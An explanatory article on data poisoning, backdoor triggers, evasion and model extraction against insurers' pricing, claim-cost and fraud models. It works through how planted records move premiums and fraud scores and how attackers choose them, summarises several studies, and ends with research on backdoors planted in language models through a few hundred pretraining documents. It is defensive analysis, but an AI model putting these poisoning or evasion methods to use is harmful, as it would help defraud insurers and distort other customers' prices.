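# Data poisoning and model extraction in insurance pricing, claims and fraud models: how the attacks work and which defences hold

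## What do insurers' models learn from, and who can reach them?

An insurer has to set a price before it knows what a policy will cost, so its analysts fit statistical models to old policies and claims, then use them to score new customers and claims. An attacker who gets false records into the old data may be able to shift those later scores, which is called data poisoning. In model extraction, an attacker queries a working model many times and tries to build a copy of it from the answers. An insurer's exposure to either attack depends on who supplies its data and who sees its models' results.

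### Three models and two ways of building them

A pricing model estimates how much a customer will cost in claims over the next year. If every hundred drivers of a certain type make eight claims a year, at an average of £4,000 each, the expected cost is £320 per driver. Adding £80 for expenses and profit gives a premium of £400. A claim cost model estimates the final bill once a customer reports a claim. If it estimates £2,300 for a crushed bumper, the insurer sets that much aside. A fraud score is a model's estimate of how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. The insurer might send a claim that scores 0.72 to an investigator and pay one that scores 0.05 the same day. (All these figures are illustrative.) American home and motor insurers told their supervisors that they use claim models to assign claims and work out settlement amounts, and fraud models mainly to refer claims for further investigation,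 according to InsuranceNewsNet, in *NAIC: 70% of homeowner insurers are using AI, or are interested*.

The standard tool for pricing is the generalised linear model (GLM), which usually multiplies a base premium by one number for each rating factor, a characteristic such as age or postcode that changes the premium. If the base premium is the £400 above, multiplying it by 1.5 for a driver under 25, 1.2 for a postcode with many thefts and 0.9 for a car kept in a garage overnight gives a premium of £648. The analyst chooses the factors, and an algorithm finds the multipliers that best fit past claims. The past policies, claims and investigation outcomes from which the insurer estimates a model are called training data. In the most common model of claim counts, the total number of claims predicted for each category in the training data, such as drivers under 25, equals the number recorded, so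 adding a claim to the record changes at least one multiplier.

Gradient-boosted trees predict cost by adding up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. A decision tree sorts records by yes-or-no questions and attaches a number to each end point. The algorithm might start everyone at an average cost of £300. That is too low for young drivers, so the first tree adds £90 for drivers under 25 and takes £15 off everyone else. Young drivers with powerful cars still cost more than predicted, so the second tree adds £40 for them. Such a driver is now at £430, with perhaps several hundred trees to go. The algorithm can therefore capture the extra cost of combining youth and horsepower without anyone specifying it in advance. But a person cannot read several hundred trees like a table, so a distorted model is harder to notice by eye than a strange multiplier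 in a GLM.

How many insurers use such models depends a good deal on what one counts. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, asked 209 insurers and reinsurers about their position in 2022. According to its *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024), half of the respondents used AI in non-life insurance, which includes motor and home cover. Eighty-two used it to detect fraud, 78 in claims management and 71 in pricing, though some may have counted uses they were only planning. Most had chosen advanced regressions or tree-based methods, which are closely related to the two just described.

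The American figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* reported that 193 of the larger companies answered its motor survey. About 88% used or planned to use AI or machine learning, and 70% reported it in claims, according to Mondaq (2022). NAIC (2023) found that 136 of 194 home insurers used it, planned to use it or were exploring it, and NAIC (2025) counted 86 of 93 health insurers. The health figure is not directly comparable with the others, because the health survey included generalised linear models (GLMs) and the motor and home surveys covered only "more advanced" models. A motor insurer that prices entirely by GLM could have answered no, even though its prices also come from past records that somebody wrote.

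Insurers are also adopting generative AI, which produces text and images. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) found nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers using it, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. It matters here mainly because it may come to handle the documents that feed the older models. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the survey, insurers expect wider use of AI agents in claims, underwriting and fraud detection within three to five years.

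### One motor policy, from quote to retraining

Suppose a 23-year-old driver wants to insure a small hatchback. She or a broker fills in a form on a comparison site, and an outside data vendor adds the car's specification and her claims history. The quote interface, meaning the website or API that returns a premium for the details entered, returns £648. Anyone can request a quote, including people who don't intend to buy, so the interface is the obvious place to try to copy a pricing model.

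A driver may choose a policy with a telematics device, a box or phone app that records speed, braking and hours of driving all year. In 2022, 17% of the insurers in EIOPA's sample sold such a motor policy. The price difference was mostly between 1% and 10%, and some insurers did not use the data in pricing, so a false telematics record is currently worth less than a false claims history.

In March another car hits the driver's car. She describes the accident and sends photographs, any of which could now come from an image generator. A repairer writes an estimate and then an invoice, and a clinic writes a report on her neck. The claim cost model predicts the cost for the claims handler, and the fraud model gives a score. The driver never sees the score, but she can roughly infer it from whether the money arrives quickly or a letter asks for more documents.

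Finally the handler closes the claim and records its cost, its cause and whether it looked honest. Some months later an analyst adds the record to the training data and retrains the models, that is, estimates them again on newer data. Practice varies between insurers, but the access usually looks something like this:

| Step | Who can write data | Who can see an output |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Customer, broker, outside data vendor | Customer, broker, comparison site (the premium) |
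| Policy year | Telematics device, customer | Customer (driving feedback, renewal premium) |
| Claim | Customer, other driver, repairer, clinic | Claims handler (cost estimate); customer (settlement offer) |
| Fraud check | Investigator, outside data vendor | Handler and investigator (fraud score); customer and repairer (payment or delay) |
| Retraining | Insurer's employees, outside software supplier | Anyone who asks for a quote (the new prices) |

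The software supplier is included because insurers buy some of this work from outside. In EIOPA's survey, outside providers had built 34% of the AI applications that insurers reported, though insurers kept more of the pricing and underwriting work in-house.

A training record contains a description, such as the driver's age, the car and the kind of accident, and a label, which is the outcome the model should learn to predict. For a pricing model, the label is the cost of the claims, and repairers and clinics supply much of that figure. For a fraud model, the label is the result of an investigation, which an employee records. A dishonest claimant can therefore choose the description but not the label. However, insurers investigate few claims, and if an insurer records every uninvestigated claim as honest, a fraudulent claim that escapes investigation gets the label "honest" by default.

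### Four attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a standard vocabulary for attacks on models. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks first by whether they happen while the owner trains the model or once it is in use.

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training data to change what a model learns. A group of drivers might take out policies under false addresses in one postcode and make no claims on them, hoping for a lower multiplier there next year. Vassilev and colleagues use the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the attacker controls the description but not the label. Their example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software labels it. Insurance fraud detection works in much the same way, since a dishonest claimant describes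 the claim but a fraud investigator labels it.

A backdoor is a poisoned association that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output when a certain pattern of features appears. Suppose a ring files forty small, harmless claims with the same clinic, type of accident and hour of the night for the report. The insurer pays them and records them as honest. If the retrained model has learned the association, a large false claim with the same combination gets a low fraud score. Backdoors are the only attacks in the taxonomy that require control of both the training data and the later input. That control is hard to get for an outsider attacking an image classifier, but an insurance customer has it almost automatically, because the claims customers file this year become training records for next year's model.

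In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a single input, such as a claim, so that an already trained model misjudges it, without touching the training data. Model extraction here means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries; the NIST definition is slightly wider and covers any attempt to learn a model's structure or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards another attack. A fraudster with a decent copy of a fraud model can test versions of a false claim on it until one scores low, then submit that version to the insurer.

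They also consider poisoning difficult in practice, since the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they list all involved systems that kept learning from new data. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter. In another incident, someone submitted near-identical samples of one ransomware family so that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, would misclassify it. None of these incidents involved an insurer. Insurers usually retrain on a schedule, with an analyst reviewing the results, so an attacker is unlikely to corrupt a tariff within a day. The Gmail case is more relevant to insurers because the attackers sent ordinary inputs through the ordinary channel and waited for the model to update.

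### The altered mammogram

The best-known demonstration on insurance claims is an evasion attack. Amerirad and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, imagined a health insurer that uses software to read mammograms (breast X-rays) and reimburses more for a malignant tumour than for a benign one. They took the 116 images showing an abnormality, 64 benign and 52 malignant, from a public collection and added rotated copies to enlarge the set. They then trained a neural network until it classified 97% of the test images correctly.

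They then altered the images in two ways. Projected gradient descent shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error, repeats the step, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. The universal attack uses one faint pattern that works on many images. Either method could make the network classify a benign tumour as malignant, sometimes with more confidence than it had in the correct answer before the change. Larger changes worked more reliably but were easier for a trained observer to spot.

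This is not poisoning, because the network did not change. Amerirad and colleagues altered the images after they had finished training it, so the next patient's unaltered mammogram would get the same reading as before. If they had instead added mislabelled images to the training set, the network might have misread the next patient's mammogram even though no one had altered it.

The study is small, and at least one of its accuracy figures must be wrong. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on malignant images and the accuracy on benign ones, yet the 97% is lower than both of the rates given for the test set (97.7% and 99.76%). A bigger limitation is that the attackers had built the model they attacked. Projected gradient descent requires knowledge of how each pixel affects the model's error, which a patient submitting a claim doesn't have unless she has first obtained a copy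 of the model or built a similar one. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred their images. An insurer should probably expect more of that than of projected gradient descent.

### Where fraud ends and poisoning begins

Most people who lie to an insurer want a single payment. Amerirad and colleagues separate soft fraud, where someone in a real accident exaggerates an injury, from hard fraud, which is planned, for example with false papers for an accident. In health insurance, hospitals, doctors and nurses sometimes take part. Amerirad and colleagues cite an estimate by Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers, that fraud amounts to 10% of claims by value, or €13 billion a year.

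Poisoning aims to influence a model's later decisions. If an insurer announced that it would never retrain its models again, an ordinary fraudster would still submit the same claim to get the money, but a poisoner would have no reason to. Schemes with both aims would continue in part, such as a ring that collects on small false claims while building up a clean history for its clinic.

However, the training data do not record a claimant's intent. When an exaggerated neck injury goes unnoticed, the pricing model learns that the inflated cost is typical of similar drivers, and the fraud model learns from the claim as an example of an honest one. Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023), in *Adversarial AI in Insurance*, a companion to the mammogram study, warn that distorted customer data can permanently harm an insurer's dataset and that, on a large scale, the insurer may hold too little in reserve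 because it underestimates its customers' risk. They do not measure how often this happens. As early as 2002, Artís and colleagues adjusted a fraud model for motor claims to allow for mislabelled claims.

False records in an insurer's training data don't prove that someone poisoned it deliberately, though the insurer has a reason to remove them either way. Ordinary fraud mostly pushes recorded costs up, because people commit it to be paid more. A poisoner can choose whether to push them up or down, which group of customers to target, and which records will move the model furthest.

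### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Security specialists describe an attacker with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Calling a pricing model "vulnerable" means very little without a threat model.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker may have: making a system useless, making it wrong in the attacker's favour, and getting confidential information out of it. They place model extraction under the third. Far more people would gain from an insurer that is wrong about a single postcode or clinic than from one whose prices are all nonsense.

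A white-box attacker has the training data and every detail of the model, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as which rating factors the insurer uses but not the multipliers. A customer is normally a black-box attacker, but a pricing analyst who left the insurer last month knows more about the model.

The table above indicates what different attackers can reach or change. A rival who wants to copy a tariff needs only the quote interface and time, and has no reason to alter training records. An employee or a software supplier may be able to change labels or code. A chain of repair shops has an intermediate level of access. It writes the cost figure on every claim it handles and sees which of its invoices the insurer pays without question, but it knows nothing about the model behind those payments. Whether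 it can change a premium depends on how much weight the model gives those figures and how many of them the chain can supply.

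## How does false training data change a premium or a fraud score?

Suppose an insurer groups drivers with the same combination of rating factors into rating cells. One cell, young drivers of small hatchbacks in a single postcode, has 20 claims in 200 policy-years (a policy-year is one car insured for one year), so its claim frequency is 0.10 a year. At £4,000 a claim, the expected cost is £400 per driver, and adding £80 for expenses and profit makes the premium £480.

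Somebody now gets fifty invented policy-years without a claim into the records. The insurer divides the same 20 claims by 250 policy-years, arrives at a frequency of 0.08 and charges £400. (These figures are illustrative, as are the other worked examples below.)

Deleting four of the 20 claims would have had the same effect, so an employee who can erase claims needs far fewer changes than an outsider who can only take out policies. Raising the price also takes fewer added records than lowering it. Five invented policies with one claim each would raise the claim frequency to 25/205, or about 0.12.

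### How much credibility weighting absorbs

Twenty claims is a small number, and the same drivers could easily have made 15 or 25 by chance. Actuaries therefore often blend a cell's own record with a broader average. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, gives the formula:

*R* = *Z* × *X* + (1 − *Z*) × *M*

*X* is the cell's own average, *M* is the average for a wider group, and *R* is the blended estimate. *Z* is the credibility weight, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the actuary trusts the cell's own record. If *Z* is 0.4 and the frequency across the whole portfolio is 0.10, the poisoned estimate is 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.092. The premium falls to £448, so the attack lowers it by £32 instead of £80. The portfolio average hardly moves, because fifty records are very few among, say, 100,000.

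One way to set the weight is the square-root rule, *Z* = √(*n*/*n*₀). Here *n* is the number of claims in the cell, and *n*₀ is the number at which the actuary would trust the cell's record completely. If *n*₀ is 125, twenty claims get a weight of 0.4. Setting *n*₀ at 125 means requiring the observed number of claims to fall within about 15% of the expected number nine times out of ten. A stricter standard, within 5% nineteen times out of twenty, requires about 1,537 claims. Twenty claims would then get a weight of 0.11, and the poisoned estimate would be just under 0.098.

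The square-root rule bases the weight on the number of claims, so invented claim-free years leave it unchanged. Bühlmann credibility, another standard method, bases the weight on the amount of experience, measured here in policy-years, so the false records also raise the weight. The formula is *Z* = *m*/(*m* + *K*), where *m* is the number of policy-years and *K* is a constant the actuary estimates from the data. If *K* is 300, increasing the policy-years from 200 to 250 raises the weight from 0.4 to 0.45, and the estimate drops to 0.091.

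This protection would also make the insurer overcharge drivers in the cell if their frequency really were 0.08. The insurer would still estimate 0.092, because the formula treats real and invented drivers the same way.

### Why rare categories are the weak point

An ordinary GLM has no such weighting built in. Klinker's *Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Ratemaking* (2011) points out that a GLM gives a category with few records a large standard error, a measure of uncertainty, but does not pull its estimate towards the average. The large standard error warns the analyst, but those few records still determine the multiplier.

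Take a make of car with five policy-years on record. Judging by the drivers' ages, postcodes and other factors, the insurer would expect 0.5 claims from them, and they made one. A standard model of claim counts matches the recorded total in each category, so the multiplier for this make is 1/0.5, or 2. Five more invented policy-years of the same kind, all claim-free, double the expected number to 1, and the multiplier falls to 1. The expected cost for that make has halved. For a make with 20,000 policy-years and 2,000 claims, the same five records would change the multiplier by about 0.025%. (A real refit would also adjust the other multipliers slightly.)

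Actuaries have several ways to bring credibility into a GLM. *Credibility theory and GLM revisited* (Ohlsson and Johansson, 2003) combines ordinary rating factors with credibility estimates for factors that have many levels, some of them with too little data. Akur8 (2024), which sells pricing software, recommends the lasso, a penalty that pulls each multiplier towards 1 unless the data support a difference. Applying the square-root rule to the rare make shows how much this kind of shrinkage can help. One claim gets a weight of √(1/125), or 0.09, so the multiplier starts at 1.09 rather than 2, and the false records can only bring it down to 1.

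It is unclear how many insurers do this. Klinker wrote that earlier attempts to add credibility to GLMs did not appear to have caught on. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, by Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, still lists factors with many levels as a practical challenge for pricing actuaries.

For gradient-boosted trees, the analyst can instead limit the effect of false records by setting a minimum number of records for each leaf, or end point of a tree. A leaf's value is roughly the average error that the earlier trees have left in its group of records. Suppose a false record shows a cost £2,000 below the prediction, while the predictions for the other records in its leaf are correct. The false record lowers the average by £100 in a leaf of 20 records and by £10 in a leaf of 200.

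But that limit applies to a single tree, and a minimum that looks safe for one tree may not be safe for the whole model. The algorithm usually applies only a fraction of each tree's correction, say a tenth, and then builds several hundred more trees. Suppose the false record lands in a leaf of the minimum size every time, with different neighbours. With a minimum of 20, each tree closes 0.5% of the remaining gap between the prediction and the false figure. After 500 trees, about 92% of the gap has gone, at least for a customer who matches the false record exactly. With a minimum of 200, only 22% has gone. These figures are pessimistic, since the record will often land in bigger leaves.

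In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in a boosted-tree model of health claims, where one false record halved the prediction for an identical customer despite a minimum leaf size of 27. Their motor fraud model, with a minimum of 170, was much harder to manipulate. It became far less robust when they cut the minimum to 20, but they also allowed nearly ten times as many leaves and built more trees, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of leaf size. Their most successful attack on the fraud models used a make of car that appeared only three times in the training data.

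### How an attacker would choose the records

For a single cell the choice is easy, but a real tariff may have hundreds of multipliers that all shift a little when the insurer refits the model. Researchers write the attacker's task as a two-level optimisation, in which the attacker chooses records knowing that the insurer will then fit its model to them. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, give the standard form for regression. In slightly simpler notation it is:

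Attacker: choose *P* to maximise *W*(*V*, *θ*\*)

Insurer: *θ*\* is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, *θ*)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the rating cell |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | The genuine training data | 200 policy-years with 20 claims |
| *P* | The planted records, up to some maximum number | 50 claim-free policy-years |
| *D* ∪ *P* | Both sets together, which the insurer cannot tell apart | 250 policy-years with 20 claims |
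| *θ* | The model's parameters | The claim frequency |
| *L* | The insurer's measure of how badly the model fits | The average squared error |
| *θ*\* | The parameters the insurer ends up with | 0.08 |
| *V* | The genuine cases on which the attacker measures success | Next year's drivers in the cell |
| *W* | The attacker's gain | The fall in the estimated frequency |

In the rating cell, the exact solution to the insurer's line is the average frequency, 20/(200 + *p*), which minimises the squared error. Here *p* is the number of planted policy-years. The attacker's gain is therefore 0.10 − 20/(200 + *p*). It grows with every planted record, though by less each time, so she plants as many as she can.

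When the model has hundreds of parameters, she has to search for records that raise *W*. She starts with some plausible records, alters one slightly in the direction that raises *W*, refits her own copy of the model, and repeats this until *W* stops rising. To do this exactly she needs the insurer's training data, but she can approximate it with similar data from elsewhere. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, treats the other poisoning methods as heuristics for this problem and notes that the early attacks worked only where the insurer's line has an exact solution. This search is harder with boosted trees, because a small change to a record often does nothing until it changes the answer to one of the yes-or-no questions, and then the prediction jumps.

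### Which attacks show up in overall accuracy?

An attacker who wants to make the model useless would let *V* cover all customers and let *W* be the total error. Jagielski and colleagues tested only attacks of this kind. An insurer has a good chance of noticing such attacks because, according to NIST, the usual performance measures generally reveal them.

An attacker who wants cheaper cover for one group would put only that group in *V*. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes such targeted attacks as a "min-min" problem, in which the attacker minimises the distance between the model's output and the output she wants, while the model's owner minimises its error on the training data. NIST notes that the number of records needed is proportional to the size of the group. In the rating cell, lowering the claim frequency from 0.10 to 0.08 takes one false claim-free year for every four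 genuine policy-years, whether the cell has 200 genuine years or 20,000.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless for detecting this attack. In a portfolio of 100,000 policies with 10,000 expected claims, the poisoned cell lowers the predicted total by four claims, while chance alone typically moves the actual total by about 100 from one year to the next. Even an analyst who checked the right cell would see about 20 claims in a year against a prediction of 16, which is within ordinary variation. After five years she would see about 100 against 80, which is harder to attribute to chance.

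Testing the model on its own training data does not help either, because the model predicts 20 claims in the cell and the insurer recorded 20. Many analysts hold back a random share of the records for testing, but one in five of the held-back records from this cell would also be false.

A test set may contain no examples of the pattern that triggers a backdoor. None of Kühlem and colleagues' backdoor attacks raised the overall error of their health models. The researchers also found it hard to distinguish a backdoor from an attack on a group in insurance data. An attacker can trigger an image classifier's backdoor with an odd coloured patch on a photograph, but an insurance trigger has to consist of ordinary values, such as a city, a disease and a job. Genuine customers who share those values also get the altered prediction.

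### How missed fraud becomes honest training data

A fraud model can come to favour fraudsters even if nobody deliberately poisons its training data, because uninvestigated claims may be labelled "honest" by default. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) notes that investigators examine only a fraction of past claims. *InfDetect* (2020) describes a fraud detection system for e-commerce insurance whose data contained few confirmed frauds and many claims of unknown status. Its developers collected more labels by randomly sampling claims with "no observable risk", some of which may have been fraudulent.

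Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 neck-injury claims that fit one pattern every year, and 100 of them are fraudulent. The model's fraud score for the pattern starts, correctly, at 0.10. The insurer investigates a share of the claims equal to five times the score. Its investigators are always right, and it records the claims it doesn't investigate as honest. At the end of each year, it retrains the model on that year's claims.

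| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score for the pattern | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Claims investigated | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Frauds found | 50 | 25 | 12 or 13 |
| Frauds recorded as honest | 50 | 75 | 87 or 88 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 5% | 2.5% | About 1.25% |

After two rounds of retraining, the score has fallen by three-quarters, although customers commit as much fraud as before. The missed frauds lower the score, so the insurer investigates fewer claims and misses more fraud the following year. The score would fall more slowly if the insurer trained on several years of data together. After the second year, for example, its recorded fraud rate would be 3.75% instead of 2.5%.

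A ring can speed this up by filing harmless claims in the same pattern. If it files 250 a year, the insurer still finds 50 frauds in the first year, but among 1,250 claims, so it records a fraud rate of 4%. In the second year the insurer investigates 20% of the claims, finds 20 frauds and records a rate of 1.6%. In the third year it investigates 8% and finds only eight of the 100 frauds.

Training only on investigated claims solves the problem in the example, because the insurer picks the claims to investigate at random within the pattern. It finds 50 frauds among 500 investigated claims, so the score stays at 0.10. The 250 harmless claims would then lower the score to 0.08, the true rate in the enlarged group, and further retraining would leave it there.

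Real insurers, however, usually investigate the claims with the highest scores, which creates a different problem. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated a model that learned only from investigated claims, each described by two characteristics on a scale from 0 to 1. The true weight of each characteristic was 1, but the model started from estimates of 2 and 1. When the simulated insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud, it picked a claim that scored 1 on both characteristics every time. From these claims the model could learn that the two weights add up to 2, but not what each weight was. Its estimates might end up at 1.5 and 0.5, for example, and it would then underestimate fraud in claims where only the second characteristic was high. The estimates were still wrong after 1,000 investigations.

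Revelas and colleagues then chose claims to investigate at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. High-scoring claims were still investigated most often, but the model was also trained on others, and its estimates settled around the true weights. They have not proved that this always works, and nobody in the simulation was trying to manipulate the model. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) deals with the opposite gap at some companies, where nobody verifies the cases that the fraud model flags, so false alarms enter the next training set as fraud.

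Random checks would also help the insurer in the neck-injury example. By the third year the fraud score for the pattern is 0.025, so the insurer would expect to find at most one fraud if it checked twenty of the 1,000 claims at random, but on average it would find two.

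## How many false records does it take, and could an attacker get them in?

Researchers at the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz needed one false record to mislead one insurance model and more than 200 to mislead another. In their December 2024 study, Kühlem and colleagues planted backdoors in models of health claims and motor fraud. They built a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network for each task. Both datasets came from Kaggle, a data-sharing website, not from Debeka's customer records.

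### One record in the health data

The health dataset lists the age, weight, city, job and illnesses of 15,000 customers, and the amount each claimed, which ranged from 1,122 to 63,770. After removing duplicates and setting aside test records, the researchers had 11,123 records for training.

They then invented three customers. The first was a 20-year-old accountant in York who smoked, had heart disease and diabetes, and had claimed only 12,645, far less than the models predicted for someone like her. Her illnesses, city and job formed the trigger, and the other details could vary.

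Adding a single copy of this customer to the training data cut both models' predictions for an identical customer by about half. The researchers also tested 20 made-up customers who shared the trigger but differed in most other ways. Their median prediction also fell quickly, though by less, probably because it started lower. Planting either of the other two invented customers worked about as well. When the researchers varied the details outside the trigger in each planted record, the tree model's prediction for the original customer fell more slowly, but the backdoor still worked after a few records.

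One record is 0.009% of the training data, and a rough calculation shows why the overall error did not noticeably change. The tree model's root mean squared error, an average that gives large mistakes extra weight, was about 2,200 on 1,391 test customers. If one of those customers happened to match the trigger, and a prediction that had been exactly right became 15,000 too low, the error would rise to about 2,240, an increase few analysts would investigate.

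### Two hundred in the motor fraud data

The motor dataset has 15,420 claims, 923 of them fraudulent, and the researchers trained on 12,335. They again invented three records, this time claims labelled "honest", and added them ten at a time, up to 1,000. They counted an attack as successful when the fraud score fell below 0.5, where the model stops flagging a claim.

In most cases, the attack took at least 200 identical copies of a false claim. The best attack used a rare make of car, Mercedes (spelled "Mecedes" in the dataset). Forty copies got that exact claim past the neural network, but it took more than 200 for other claims with the same trigger to get through reliably. Fooling the tree model took still more. The researchers also wrote an algorithm to search for more effective false claims, but found none that did much better.

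Varying the planted claims would make them harder to spot, but the attack then mostly failed. Two of the three triggers failed completely. The third, the Mercedes trigger, failed against the tree model and worked against the neural network only for the original claim. Even 1,000 planted claims, equal to 8% of the genuine training data, did not make it reliable for other claims.

The two experiments defined success differently, which exaggerates the contrast between their results. A drop in a fraud score from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as a failed attack, but the same 42% drop in a predicted health cost would count as a strong result.

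### Why was the health model so much easier to fool?

Kühlem and colleagues think the data are probably a main reason. The health dataset has 91 cities, 35 jobs and ten entries for illness, which makes 31,850 combinations for 11,123 training records. At least 20,000 combinations therefore have no genuine customer whose record could contradict a false one. The motor data have few rare values that also affect the model's predictions. They also have 32 features, against 12 for the health data, so a trigger may need to include more of them. But the trigger for the third invented health customer worked without a rare city or job, using sex, weight, body mass index, blood pressure and exercise.

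The complexity of the neural networks had little apparent effect on how easy they were to attack. Shrinking the health network from 52,291 adjustable parameters to 2,641 made no apparent difference, and enlarging the fraud network from 701 to 43,001 made it only slightly easier to attack. Complexity mattered more for the tree models. The health model became somewhat more robust with 10 leaves per tree instead of 41, and the fraud model became far less robust in a much larger version. In an experiment on e-commerce fraud, complex models were also more vulnerable to backdoors, while simple ones were easier to make useless, according to Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*.

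The study cannot isolate the effect of the minimum leaf size, because other settings differed just as much between the health and fraud models. The last row of this table applies the worst case from the earlier example of boosted trees, in which a false record always lands in a leaf of the minimum size:

| | Health model | Fraud model | Enlarged fraud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum records in a leaf | 27 | 170 | 20 |
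| Maximum leaves per tree | 41 | 52 | 500 |
| Fraction of each correction applied | 0.225 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Number of trees | 129 or 469 | 30 or 56 | 100 or 200 |
| Share of the gap one false record could close | 66% to 98% | About 1% | 18% to 33% |

The ranges are there because the researchers list two figures for the number of trees in each model. The formula suits predicted costs but is only a rough guide to a fraud score. The health model applied nearly six times as much of each correction as the fraud model and built more trees.

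Kühlem and colleagues wanted to catch as much fraud as possible, so they counted each fraudulent record about 60 times when training the tree model and 16 times when training the neural network. In a group of claims with one recorded fraud, an attacker would need 61 honest-looking records to outweigh it in the tree model. That model caught 88 of the 92 frauds in the test data, but it also flagged 639 of the 1,450 honest claims. The researchers suggest that the extra weight on fraud made it harder to get a suspicious claim classified as honest. If so, an insurer that tunes its model to flag fewer honest claims would lose some protection against poisoning, though they did not test this.

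The study has other limits. The researchers could not establish where either dataset originally came from, and the invented motor claims are dated 1994 and 1995, so the data may be about thirty years old. Removing duplicates would stop the motor attack by reducing its 200 identical claims to one, but it would not stop the health attack, where one copy is enough. However, a simple range check could have caught one of the three invented health customers, who was 74 in a dataset where nobody else is over 64.

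### Stealing from a bank while its model retrains

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), a study of payment fraud, Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated an attacker who cannot access a bank's database or choose any labels. They used real transfers from an Italian bank and added frauds, most of them synthetic.

The attacker has malware on the computers of thirty customers, so she can read their past transfers and send new ones. She trains her own fraud model on older transfers, then drafts a payment that resembles a customer's usual amounts and hours. She lowers the amount until her model no longer flags the payment, then sends it. If the bank's model also lets it through, the bank records the payment as legitimate. One or two weeks later the bank trains its model on that record, and the attacker then tries larger sums.

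Over two months, an attacker who knew nothing about the bank's model stole between about €42,000 and €350,000, depending on the type of model and how much she tried to take. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, resisted the attack best. The bank eventually caught at least one fraud against 54% to 91% of the customers, but often too late. On average, about 55 to 113 of the attacker's transfers got into a dataset of 475,767, or roughly 0.01% to 0.02%. An attacker who knew every detail of the model was never caught and stole as much as €1.03 million.

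It is hard to tell how much of this money came from poisoning. The attacker raises her amounts by design, and a model that was never retrained might also have missed some of the larger payments. Overall, Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between weekly and fortnightly retraining, except for the neural network when the attacker had full knowledge. In that case, she stole between €729,000 and €914,000 from a bank that retrained the network weekly, and between €461,000 and €555,000 from one that retrained it fortnightly.

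The simulation also assumes that the bank protects a customer only after its model flags a payment. Real customers may notice missing money and complain, and the bank can then correct the label. When an insurer pays a false claim, no customer finds money missing, so the wrong label is more likely to stay in an insurer's training data than in a bank's.

An insurer also has an advantage over a bank because it usually retrains its models less often. The attacker in the bank simulation got about four rounds of fortnightly retraining in two months. At an insurer that retrains once a year, four rounds would take four years. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), a review, lists several reasons why fraud models are harder to attack than image classifiers. Fraudsters have limited budgets, customers' behaviour changes, and the true status of a transaction may take a long time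 to emerge. Poisoned records can also lose influence as they age. The simulated bank models gave a six-month-old transfer 37% of the weight of a new one, although this also means that fresh poisoned records count for more.

More recent work suggests that a defender can't rely on planted records looking odd. Paladini and colleagues found that anomaly detection brought no consistent benefit, because the fraudulent transfers resembled the customers' own. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that, against the stealthiest attacks on models that predict a number, such as a cost, most of the defences tested left the model with a larger error than no defence. However, its experiments used standard research datasets and measured overall error, whereas a fraudster might want cheap cover for one group.

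### Language models and the 250 documents

Some insurers are starting to use language models to read claim files, and a widely reported result makes these models look easy to poison. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest but needed no more malicious documents (Davies and Gal, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The Decoder put the poisoned share at 0.00016% of the training data.

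In the rating cell, by contrast, the number of false policies needed grows with the number of genuine ones. The difference may be that genuine drivers in the cell keep pulling the estimate back towards the truth, whereas if a trigger appears almost nowhere in genuine text, there is little to correct the model, however much other text it is trained on. The attack using the accountant in York may have worked for the same reason.

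The researchers put their documents into pretraining data, the collection of text from which a language model first learns. An insurer would normally buy a finished model, so an attacker would have to get the documents into the supplier's pretraining data. The study therefore does not show that 250 false claim files would corrupt an insurer's model. A claimant's letter can change the model that reads it only if somebody later uses the letter for training.

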